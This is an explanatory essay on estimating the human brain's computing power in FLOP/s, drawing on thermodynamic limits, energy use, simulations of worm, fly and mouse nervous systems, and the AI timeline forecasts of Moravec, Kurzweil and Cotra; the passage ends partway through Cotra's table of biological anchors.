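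These comparisons start with machines that people have built, so they are closer than a spike count to the sense of brain-equivalent compute that forecasters need. Their weak point is again the estimate of what share of the brain a task uses. For translation to imply 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead of 10¹³, it would have to occupy a millionth of the brain instead of a hundredth, or Google's system would have to do only a ten-thousandth of what a translator's brain does. Some combination of the two is possible, because a human translator also understands what the text is about, and Drexler's reports of human quality come from narrow tests.

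### The least energy an erased bit can cost

Physics sets a limit on how much irreversible computing the brain can do with its energy. Suppose a memory cell contains either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and a computer resets it to 0. The number of states the cell could be in, W, falls from two to one. Entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, this requires heat:

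heat per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2

This is Landauer's principle. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most:

20 ÷ (3.0 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second

Sandberg gets a limit of 1.6 × 10²² by using 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. That value doesn't match the formula he quotes, kT ln 2, but it does match kT multiplied by the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301 instead of 0.693), so he probably used the wrong logarithm. The error makes his limit about 2.3 times too high, which matters little for a limit this loose. Leaving out the energy the brain spends on upkeep rather than signalling, which Carlsmith puts at around 40 per cent, would lower the correct limit by a factor of about 1.7.

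### From erased bits to FLOP/s

An upper limit on erased bits gives an upper limit on FLOP/s only if one FLOP is enough to replace whatever the brain does each time it erases a bit. This is a safe assumption for ordinary computer arithmetic. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result erases at least 8 bits, so a 20-watt computer at body temperature could do at most about 8 × 10²⁰ such multiplications a second. Efficient digital designs erase about 512 bits per multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ a second.

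But the brain may not do ordinary arithmetic. A calculation doesn't have to erase any bits if you can work out its input from its result. For example, finding a number's two prime factors can take an enormous number of FLOP, but it doesn't have to erase any bits, because multiplying the factors gives back the number. In principle, a computer can do any calculation without erasing bits, by saving intermediate results and then running the steps backwards to clear them.

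Several of the physicists Carlsmith consulted doubted that the brain does this. Jess Riedel pointed out that perception throws away a lot of information, since trillions of photons reach the eye and the person only has to decide which way to dodge a rock. Jared Kaplan expected computing systems to erase about one bit per operation. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, thought nearly reversible processes might play some role in the brain, but saw no evidence that biology does what engineers in his field are trying to do.

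Carlsmith is more persuaded by how much energy the brain's components use. A typical cortical spike uses between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ kT to send roughly one bit. One molecule of ATP releases about 25 kT, and the brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules a second. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do anything as useful as one FLOP, which would limit the brain to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Arguments like this depend on judgements about what biological machinery can do with its energy, rather than on Landauer's principle. They would work just as well if the minimum energy per bit were zero.

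Landauer's limit still rules out some accounts of how the brain computes. Simulating 10¹¹ neurons with the deep network that imitated a cortical cell would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. In ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, this would erase at least 1.6 × 10²² bits a second, more than twice what the limit allows, so neurons can't be doing ordinary 8-bit arithmetic at that rate. A computer might still need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s to imitate them with this network.

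The brain's real rate of erasure could be far below the limit. Sandberg cites a 2010 study of a simple neuron model in which each neuron lost about one bit per spike. If each neuron spiked once a second, 10¹¹ neurons would lose 10¹¹ bits a second, almost 70 billion times less than the limit.

### Energy per synaptic event

Sandberg describes Karlheinz Meier's calculation of the brain's energy use, which assumes 10¹¹ spikes a second at 10⁻¹⁰ joules each and 10¹⁵ synaptic transmissions a second at 10⁻¹⁴ joules (0.01 picojoules) each. On these figures, spikes and transmissions each use 10 watts, for a total of 20. Each transmission uses more than three million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

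Olin-Ammentorp instead divides the brain's total energy use by the number of synaptic events, meaning spikes arriving at synapses. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, an average firing rate of 0.7 Hz and 20 watts, he gets 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic events per joule, or about 0.03 to 0.3 picojoules each. Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, uses about 3 picojoules per FLOP. Most of the 170 AI accelerators he compares also use more than 0.3 picojoules per operation, but some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers use that much or less. He expects that within about a decade, a digital multiplication will use no more energy than a synaptic event.

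The brain's efficiency advantage is therefore fairly small if a synaptic event is worth one operation, and 100 times larger if it is worth 100. We can't use the energy figures to determine which value is right, because what gets counted in them depends on the mapping.

We could avoid counting synapses by assuming that the brain computes as efficiently as a chip. At a V100's efficiency, the brain's 20 watts would give only 7 × 10¹² FLOP/s. The brain would be 150 times as efficient as the V100 if it performed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and 15,000 times if it performed 10¹⁷. Such advantages are conceivable because the brain doesn't have to build its operations from digital switches. Sarpeshkar estimated that an 8-bit multiplication takes about 3,000 transistors in a digital circuit but only 4 to 8 in an analogue one.

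Olin-Ammentorp also compares energy per word, which doesn't involve synapses. A person who speaks 200 words a minute uses 6 joules of brain energy per word, and language models running on recent Nvidia chips use less. But the brain figure includes everything else the brain is doing, such as seeing and controlling the body, and the models use this little only when they serve many users at once. Even a fair comparison wouldn't show how many operations each word takes.

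### Estimates from communication

Computers have to move information as well as calculate with it, and AI Impacts estimates the brain's FLOP/s from how fast it moves information. The estimate starts with a supercomputer benchmark that times a search through a large random network of points and links, and scores the computer by how many links it follows per second, called traversed edges per second (TEPS). AI Impacts treats neurons as points and synapses as links, and counts each spike arriving at a synapse as following a link once, which gives the brain 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

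Eight supercomputers that AI Impacts examined had a median of 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, which is about 526 FLOP for each link followed. If the brain has the same ratio, its compute is:

low: 1.8 × 10¹³ × 526 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

high: 6.4 × 10¹⁴ × 526 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Using the mean of 1.7 billion instead of the median would raise both figures by about 12 per cent.

This estimate uses the same spike count as the mechanistic method, but assumes 526 FLOP per spike instead of 1 to 100. That figure comes from eight machines built for other purposes, and AI Impacts says it has not investigated whether the brain's ratio is similar. Carlsmith notes that the ratio has changed over time even in computers.

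Christiano suggested a version that doesn't count synapses. He estimated that the brain sends about 10¹¹ bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ over long distances, based on about 10 bits per spike. A V100 GPU moves 10¹² bytes a second to and from its memory and 3 × 10¹¹ to other chips. If we know only that the V100 moves data faster than the brain, the best guess is that it also computes at least as well, so the brain would need no more than the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

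The same reasoning gives a very different answer if we compare memory. Carlsmith points out that a V100 stores about 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes. If each synapse stores roughly one byte, matching the brain's memory takes about 3,000 to 30,000 of these chips, which together provide 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The choice of resource therefore changes the estimate by a factor of at least 3,000. Evolution and chip designers also faced different constraints, so there is little reason to expect brains and chips to balance calculation, storage and communication in the same way.

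### How much does the agreement count for?

| Estimate | FLOP/s for the brain | What it shares with the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | Neuron or synapse counts, if used for scaling |
| Networks that imitate the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | The same counts, and the aim of reproducing cells |
| Visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | Neuron counts, for scaling |
| Drexler's comparisons | Below 10¹⁵ | Nothing directly |
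| Landauer's limit | Below 7 × 10²¹, if one FLOP replaces one erased bit | Nothing |
| Traversed edges | 9 × 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | The whole count of spikes at synapses |
| Bandwidth of a V100 | Up to 10¹⁴ | Neuron count and firing rate |

Most of these figures overlap with the mechanistic range, but ranges this wide would often overlap by chance. The mechanistic range spans a factor of 10,000, and the other methods together extend from 10¹² to 10²⁰ even without Landauer's limit. The traversed-edges estimate adds almost no independent evidence, since an error in the spike count would affect it and the mechanistic estimate equally. Landauer's limit is independent of the mapping, but it is about 67,000 times higher than the top of the mechanistic range, so it would be consistent with almost any estimate.

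The functional estimates are the best independent check. They are based on the performance of real machines, so they would hold even if a spike were worth a million FLOP. But some of the same people contributed to the other methods. Dario Amodei, who suggested counting one addition per spike, also suggested the visual-cortex comparison, and Drexler's analysis inspired part of that comparison. Christiano's judgement supports both the ATP estimate and the bandwidth estimate. Someone who already thinks the brain needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s may find it more natural to assume that translation uses 1 per cent of the brain than one millionth of it.

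The results make very high figures less likely. If the brain needed 10²¹ FLOP/s, it would have to perform the equivalent of five FLOP per ATP molecule, and Deep Speech 2 would have to be doing only a trillionth as much work as the brain. Both seem hard to believe, for unrelated reasons. The evidence is much weaker for choosing among figures between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Drexler's comparisons favour the lower half of that range and estimates based on traversed edges favour the upper half, but each depends on a ratio that nobody has measured in a brain.

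## How much detail have simulations of nervous systems needed?

Most disagreements about the brain's compute are over how much detail a model can leave out. Researchers can test this by simulating a real nervous system at a chosen level of detail and comparing the result with the animal.

### From groups of neurons to single molecules

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) listed levels of detail at which a brain could be simulated. They use "emulation" for a model that reproduces a brain's internal workings at some level, not only its outward behaviour. For eight levels, they estimated the compute needed to emulate a human brain, based on how many things a program would have to track and how often it would have to update them.

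| Level of detail | What the program tracks | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections between groups | 100 | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical detail | 10¹⁵ small compartments of neurons, with their voltages and ion channels | 10⁴ | 10²² |
| Metabolism | 100 substances in each of 10¹⁶ compartments | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ |
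| Proteins | 1,000 proteins and other substances in each compartment | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| States of protein complexes | 10 states for each protein | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ |
| Locations of protein complexes | 100 states or locations for each protein | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |

The figure for spiking neurons assumes that the program updates every synapse every millisecond and not only when a spike arrives, which is one reason it is higher than estimates that count spikes. (Sandberg and Bostrom also allow 10 FLOP per update at this level. If that applies to each synapse, the total should be 10¹⁹, ten times what they give.)

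How far down the table a model has to go depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that behavior at one level doesn't depend on the details below it. A computer's logic doesn't depend on the exact voltage in each transistor, so a program can imitate the computer by tracking only ones and zeros. In turbulent water, small eddies affect large ones, so a simulation that ignores the small eddies makes wrong predictions. If the brain has scale separation at some level, a model can leave out everything below that level. They treat the existence of such a level as an assumption that researchers still have to test.

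"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, where participants answered an informal poll about how much detail an emulation would need. Most answers seemed to fall between modeling spiking neurons and modeling metabolism, which corresponds to a range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Two participants were more optimistic about simpler models, while two thought the first emulations might need the states or locations of protein complexes.

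The poll is weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom give no vote count, and people who attend a workshop on brain emulation aren't a sample of neuroscientists. The 13 participants they thank include philosophers, the economist Robin Hanson, and Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, who had both published estimates of the brain's compute. Some answers also concerned a harder problem than building a machine with human abilities, which wouldn't need to preserve any particular person's memories. John Fiala, who proposed the scale of levels, thought an emulation would need at least spiking neurons to capture what is specific to one person's brain.

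### The worm's missing data

Nobody has built a model that reproduces everything the worm *C. elegans* does, although it has only 302 neurons and should be the easiest animal to simulate. Researchers published a map of its wiring in 1986, showing about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 electrical ones and 2,000 connections to muscles.

Compute was never the main obstacle to simulating small nervous systems. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that modest computer clusters could simulate the brains of snails, ants and fruit flies with several compartments per neuron. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that simulating a mouse neuron with up to five compartments takes at most 4 million FLOP/s. At that rate, the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* would need about 1.2 billion FLOP/s, which a laptop can supply.

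Researchers lack data for detailed simulations. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, aimed to simulate a whole worm, from its ion channels to its movements. But researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project had to use values from related channels in other species. Its simulated worm can crawl, but the body sends no sensory signals back to the nervous system.

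A newer model, BAAIWorm, does include this feedback. Zhao and colleagues (2024) simulated 136 of the worm's neurons, dividing each into compartments less than two micrometres long and including 14 types of ion channel. They connected the neurons to a body with 96 muscles, and the simulated worm zigzagged towards a chemical as real worms do. Removing the neurons' branches or their synapses disrupted this movement.

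BAAIWorm has far more electrical detail than a network of simple units, but it doesn't show that the worm needs that detail. Zhao and colleagues compared their neuron models with electrical recordings for only five cells. They also adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, so the resemblance isn't an independent test. The behaviour is a better test, but there is only one, and a simpler model might produce it too.

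A lack of data also limits models trained directly on recordings. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms. The best networks could predict neural activity about 20 steps ahead, at roughly 0.7 seconds per step. The researchers estimated that predicting 180 steps ahead would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

The worm is also an awkward test of the mapping because most of its neurons don't seem to fire spikes. Their voltages rise and fall gradually, so counting spikes would miss most of their signals.

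### Different settings, the same rhythm

A model may not need the exact values that worm researchers are missing. Crabs and lobsters have a small circuit whose regular rhythm moves food through the stomach. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated this circuit with three model neurons and tried about 20 million combinations of cell properties and synaptic strengths. Very different combinations produced almost the same rhythm.

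This supports low estimates of compute, because a model may not have to copy every ion channel precisely to do the same job. Evidence from worms also supports them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites studies in which up to 40 or 50 per cent of synaptic connections differed between individual worms, although they all show typical worm behaviour.

But if many settings produce the same rhythm, researchers can't use the rhythm alone to work out which settings are right. Two models that match the circuit equally well at rest may respond differently to a drug or a change in temperature. To tell them apart, researchers have to disturb the circuit and see how it responds.

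### A fly brain with one fitted number

The best evidence that simple units can be enough comes from the fruit fly. In 2024, researchers published the wiring of an adult fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Shiu and colleagues (2024) used this wiring to simulate over 127,000 neurons as leaky integrate-and-fire units.

They calculated the strength of each connection from the wiring:

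effect of one spike from A on B = W × number of synapses from A to B × (+1 or −1)

The sign is positive if A's neurotransmitter excites other cells and negative if it inhibits them. Twenty excitatory synapses have an effect of +20W, and five inhibitory ones −5W. W is the same for the whole brain and was the only value that Shiu and colleagues fitted. They made the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second and chose W so that a neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. The other values came from earlier studies of fly neurons.

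They then used the model to predict which neurons would respond to different tastes, and what would happen when experimenters activated or silenced particular cells. They also made predictions about how flies clean their antennae. Of the 164 predictions they could compare with experiments, 91 per cent were right. One new prediction, that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e inhibits feeding, turned out to be correct.

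These results are impressive for a model that leaves out dendrites, electrical synapses and slow chemical signals, and treats dopamine and serotonin as if they simply excited other neurons. If the exact shape of each neuron were essential to feeding or grooming, the model should have done much worse.

But the predictions were about fairly simple questions, such as whether a neuron takes part in a behaviour, and mostly concerned two circuits researchers already understood well. The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so it can't reproduce the brain's spontaneous activity, and it doesn't learn. Its success therefore doesn't show that the same level of detail would be enough for navigation, courtship or memory.

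The model needs very little compute. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* puts an integrate-and-fire neuron at 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond. For 127,000 neurons, this comes to:

127,000 × 4,000 to 40,000 FLOP/s ≈ 5 × 10⁸ to 5 × 10⁹ FLOP/s

The synapses add less than that. The fly's energy supply limits its neurons to an average of about 4 spikes a second, so its 50 million synapses receive at most 200 million spikes a second, and each spike takes one addition to simulate. Simulating the whole brain takes at most a few millionths of an H100's peak speed.

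Simulating 86 billion such neurons, with Carlsmith's figures for human synapses and firing rates, would take about 4 × 10¹⁴ to 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. This is in the middle of his range, but the estimate assumes that a model good enough for a fly's feeding reflexes would be good enough for human thought.

### Training a network with the fly's wiring

Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) came even closer to mapping a brain onto an artificial network. They built a network in which each unit represents a particular neuron in the fly's visual system and each connection represents a real one. The visual system repeats the same small circuit across the field of view, so they could map one part in detail and copy it 721 times, giving about 45,000 neurons.

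The researchers took the number of synapses between each pair of cells from the wiring, and used data on gene activity to determine which connections excite and which inhibit. They didn't know how strong a single synapse is or how quickly each type of neuron responds, so they found these values by training the network on scenes from an animated film. They adjusted the values until a second network could estimate the speed and direction of motion in each part of the scene from the activity of some of the first network's units.

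The training used no recordings from flies, but the units came to behave like the neurons they represent. Some responded when light got brighter and others when it got darker. The units for two types of motion-sensing neuron, T4 and T5, responded most strongly to motion in the same directions as the real cells do. When the researchers changed the wiring or the signs of the connections, the network worked less well.

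Here, a unit in an artificial network could stand for a neuron, even though the units don't spike and each adds up its inputs without any dendrites. Besides a wiring map, the method requires knowing what this part of the brain is for. The researchers chose motion detection because decades of experiments had shown that flies do it there. For most of the human brain, nobody could specify the task so precisely.

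The model needed few fitted values because all neurons of a type share the same ones, much as a convolutional network uses one filter across a whole image. This works in a visual system with hundreds of nearly identical columns, but may not in areas where each neuron's connections depend on what the animal has learned.

### What a wiring map leaves open

The fly results seem to conflict with those from the worm, where a simulation based on the wiring predicted signals between neurons very poorly. This may be partly because the worm researchers measured the size of responses between thousands of pairs of neurons, which is much harder to predict than whether a taste neuron triggers feeding. Chemical signals outside the wiring also seem to be especially important in the worm.

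A wiring map made with an electron microscope shows little about a cell's receptors and ion channels, which determine how the cell responds. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes inferring a circuit's function from its structure as an unsolved problem. But Holler and colleagues (2021) found that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength, so a map can show more than which cells connect.

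Researchers can fill other gaps by interfering with neurons. Cowley and colleagues (2024) genetically silenced 23 types of visual neuron in male flies, one type at a time, and recorded how the males courted females. They then trained an artificial network with one unit for each type. When training on data from flies with a silenced type, they set that type's unit to zero, so the network had to learn what the type contributes to behaviour. The network was trained only on behaviour, but its units' activity had a correlation of 0.35 with recordings from real neurons.

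Testing every pair of neurons in this way is impossible in a fly, but researchers can use the wiring diagram to choose which pairs to test. Only about 0.01 per cent of pairs have a synapse between them. If neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, researchers need about 10,000 times fewer measurements. That assumption may not hold, because some pairs of neurons in the worm influence each other without any synapses between them.

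### A fly with a body

A brain model is easier to compare with an animal if it controls a body, but a lifelike body can make the model look better than it is. NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly based on X-ray scans, has 65 body segments and walks as real flies do, moving three legs at a time. Its 2024 version used Lappalainen and colleagues' visual network to follow another simulated fly, so part of the fly's real wiring helped control behaviour.

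Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built another simulated fly that walks, turns sharply in the air and flies through winding trenches. It is controlled by an artificial neural network trained by trial and error and by imitating recordings of real flies. Its movements are realistic, but they reveal little about how much neural detail a simulated fly needs, because the training could produce them without copying the fly's brain.

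Any claim to have emulated a fly with a body depends on how much of the fly's behaviour the brain model produces. If the brain model only decides when to walk or turn, and a separately trained controller moves the legs, much of what looks like fly behaviour comes from the controller. One way to test whether the model's wiring is responsible for the behaviour is to scramble it and see whether the simulated fly behaves any worse.

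*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of the same report (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), requires a minimal brain emulation to include nearly all of an animal's neurons, follow an accurate wiring map, distinguish types of cell, use at least simple point neurons and run on the timescale of spikes. A model could meet these conditions, and so count as an emulation, without learning anything or predicting the animal's behaviour well. There are also commercial interests in claims about brain emulation. Philip Shiu, who led the whole-brain fly study and co-wrote the report, owns shares in Eon Systems, a company that works on brain emulation.

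### Larger brains, less data

Simulations of mammals include many more neurons but are based on much less wiring data. The Blue Brain Project's model of part of a rat's cortex, published in 2024, has 4.2 million neurons with branches and realistic ion channels, connected by 14.2 billion synapses. No wiring map existed, so the researchers placed the cells according to their known densities, connected branches that came close to each other, and then removed connections until the number of synapses matched measurements.

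The model's activity, including its responses to a touch on the whiskers, resembled recordings from living animals. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that its wiring is only statistically realistic. As with the crab circuit, a model with the wrong connections or cell properties could produce similar activity.

The Allen Institute's model of mouse visual cortex tests the value of detail more directly. Billeh and colleagues (2020) simulated about 52,000 neurons with branches, surrounded by 179,000 point neurons, and adjusted the connections until the firing rates matched recordings. They also made a version with the same connections in which every cell was a point neuron. The two versions had similar distributions of firing rates, so the branches made little difference to that measure.

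In 2023, Rimehaug and colleagues found that although the model matched firing rates, it didn't match recordings that show where current flows into and out of cells in each layer of the cortex. They improved the match by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas, so at least some of the error came from the wiring and not from neurons that were too simple.

In 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute and Japan simulated the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Carlsmith puts Fugaku's speed at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Current computers can therefore simulate detailed neurons at this scale. But the simulation can't show that the model works like a mouse's cortex, because the largest piece of mouse cortex anyone has densely mapped is one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons.

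Estimates of the compute needed to simulate a whole mouse brain still vary widely. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, based on 70 million neurons with one to five compartments each. The web edition by Zanichelli and colleagues gives 5 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, 50 to 100 times as much. It also gives about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for a human brain, 100 times the top of Carlsmith's range. Both editions estimate that simulating a mouse brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, or four to seven of the largest AI chips.

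The data are expensive compared with these computing needs. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that mapping a mouse brain's wiring would cost $200 million to $300 million for the images and another $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the tracing of neurons. Those costs may fall quickly. In 2025, the developers of PATHFINDER, an AI system for tracing neurons, reported that it made this correction 84 times faster.

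### Complete data on a microprocessor

Better data may still not reveal which details a model can leave out. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording argued this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), using the MOS 6502 microprocessor. They simulated its roughly 3,500 transistors while it ran three video games, including Donkey Kong. This gave them a perfect wiring map and a complete recording of every part, which neuroscientists lack.

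They then applied standard methods from neuroscience. For example, they disabled one transistor at a time and found that disabling some of them stopped one game but not the others. These transistors carry out basic operations that only that game happened to need, but a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that they are specialised for Donkey Kong. The other methods also found patterns in the data, but none revealed how the chip processes information.

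Jonas and Kording's virtual chip shows that copying a system doesn't require understanding it. The chip could run games because it reproduced every transistor. Sandberg and Bostrom argue similarly that an accurate copy of a brain's parts and their interactions should behave like the original, even if nobody can explain why.

Understanding a system becomes necessary when someone wants to simulate it with less compute. An engineer who knows the 6502's instructions can write a program that carries them out directly, without simulating the transistors, and plays the same games with far less arithmetic. Someone who has only the recordings can't tell that the instructions matter and the exact voltages don't. This suggests that early brain simulations may need much more compute than later ones, and that we won't be able to infer the minimum from the compute they use.

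The comparison has limits. Engineers designed the chip, and a single broken transistor can stop it from working, while brains often keep working when cells die. Researchers can also find out which details matter without understanding the whole system. Sandberg and Bostrom propose building a model with as much detail as possible and then simplifying it until its behaviour changes. Billeh and colleagues' two versions of a visual cortex model are a small example. But the detailed model must first behave like the animal, and researchers don't yet have one that does so for a whole nervous system, even the worm's.

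## How have forecasters used brain compute to date advanced AI?

A figure for the brain's compute becomes a date once a forecaster knows how much computing a budget buys today and how fast that amount grows:

years to wait = log₂(compute needed ÷ compute available now) × doubling time

The formula only says when the hardware will exist. It takes a further assumption to say that AI will arrive with it.

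### Moravec's $1,000 brain

Hans Moravec, who made the retina estimate, revised his forecast for three decades. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in the early 1970s most AI researchers thought their computers, which did a million operations a second, were already fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. He compared the brain's switching operations with a computer's and concluded that matching the brain would take a million times more computing power.

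| When he made it | Brain, operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of the Apollo programme | About 1984 |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Between the last two rows, Moravec's estimate of the computing needed per dollar rose a hundredfold, but his predicted date hardly moved because the price of computing had started to fall faster. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he says performance doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s.

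Moravec chose $1,000 because he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate for the brain, but he expected their owners to use them for physics and mathematics. He thought AI improved about as fast as the hardware available to researchers. For instance, a computer that ran a million instructions a second could track a white line, and one a hundred times faster could follow a road.

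He used chess to support his figure. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the computing power he attributed to a brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov used his brain at one-thirtieth efficiency when playing chess. This is weak support, since nobody had measured that efficiency.

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. Grace (2015) found computing prices fairly consistent with his graph, which she read as showing about 2.3 million MIPS (million instructions per second) for $1,000 in 2015. His brain figure of 100 million MIPS was 43 times higher, or a little over five doublings away. In Ray Kurzweil's data, the best chips reached roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000 by 2023, although these were AI chips, whose operations are simpler than the general-purpose instructions Moravec had in mind.

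Moravec's forecast about AI was less accurate. By the mid-2020s, AI systems could hold conversations and write programs, but no $1,000 computer was running a robot with a person's general abilities. He also wrongly expected that AI would not advance until machines were cheap, whereas companies built giant data centres for it. He did foresee that large computers would train AI systems and much smaller ones would run the copies.

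### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* puts the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He considered this cautious, since his estimates from individual brain regions came to only 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020. He expected the software to follow by the end of the decade, so that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In an earlier interview, Edge's *The Singularity*, he had called the software the more controversial part.

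His other date, 2045, is for the "singularity", when he thinks people will merge with machines and become vastly more intelligent. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations a second and the world spends $10¹² a year on computing:

new machines each year: 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second

all human brains: 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁶ = 10²⁶ calculations per second

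Kurzweil dates advanced AI to the year in which newly built machines would have a billion times the computing power of humanity. AI Impacts objects that the choice of a billion is unexplained. By Kurzweil's figures, the machines built in a single year would match all human brains in the early 2030s, which might already be disruptive enough.

Kurzweil argued that errors in the brain compute estimate hardly matter, because he calculated that even if it were a thousand times too low, the singularity would come only about eight years later. But hardware improved more slowly than he forecast. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) points out that Kurzweil's forecast implied $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2023, and that his own data fall short of this by a factor of a hundred. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing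 as in 2005. That means computing per dollar doubled roughly every 16 months, rather than every 11 months as his forecast required.

Kurzweil's new book keeps the date of 2045 but lowers the brain compute estimate by a factor of a hundred, to 10¹⁴, which exactly offsets the hardware shortfall. He may have had good reasons for the change, since 10¹⁴ was among his original estimates. But a forecast is hard to test if its estimate of brain compute can change this much without changing the date.

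The prediction for 2029 isn't due yet. Even if it comes true, it may be for a different reason than he gave. He expected brain scanning to supply the software, but most of the recent progress has come from training large networks on data.

### From a brain to a training run

Moravec and Kurzweil compared the brain with a machine that runs a finished system. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked how much compute it would take to train such a system. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she estimates this in several ways, each starting from a different biological quantity, or "anchor". TAI stands for transformative AI, which she thinks could raise world economic growth from about 3 per cent a year to about 30 per cent.

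Ajeya Cotra starts with a central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, based on Carlsmith's work, and multiplies it by ten because human designs are probably less efficient than evolved ones. This gives 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which the model does what a person would do in one second.

Cotra next estimates model size. Most networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and Cotra thinks 0.1 to 10 runs a second would be enough. This range fits how often spikes reach a synapse and how fast people talk, read and react. A model would then use 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chooses about 30, which gives a central estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain.

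Training data come next. Cotra's formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the FLOP per subjective second, and N is the number of training examples, which increases with the number of parameters. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. Feedback is almost immediate when a model predicts the next word, but the results of a business strategy may take years to appear.

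With a horizon of 32 seconds and 3 × 10¹³ examples, the total is:

10¹⁶ × 32 × 3 × 10¹³ ≈ 10³¹ FLOP

A larger brain figure, F, increases the compute for each training example and also implies more parameters, which need more examples. Cotra finds that a tenfold change in F changes training FLOP by a factor of about a hundred.

She calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Short horizons might be enough if a model that learns to predict text picks up concepts it can use for almost anything. Long horizons might be necessary if transformative AI has to learn new skills over months or years, as people do, since natural selection shaped that ability in people over whole lifetimes.

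Training could also mix short and long tasks. In one of her examples, a fraction q of the data goes to one-second tasks, the same fraction of what remains goes to ten-second tasks, and so on up to 32 years. Nobody knows the right value of q, and the average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 but 4.4 years, about 150,000 times longer, if q is 0.2.

### The six anchors

| Anchor | Starting point | Median training FLOP |
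|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's compute from birth to age 32 | 10²⁷ |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-sized model, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ |
| Genome | Brain-sized runtime compute, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes; horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium-horizon network | Brain-sized model, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long-horizon network | Brain-sized model, horizon of 9 hours to 32 years | 10³⁸ |
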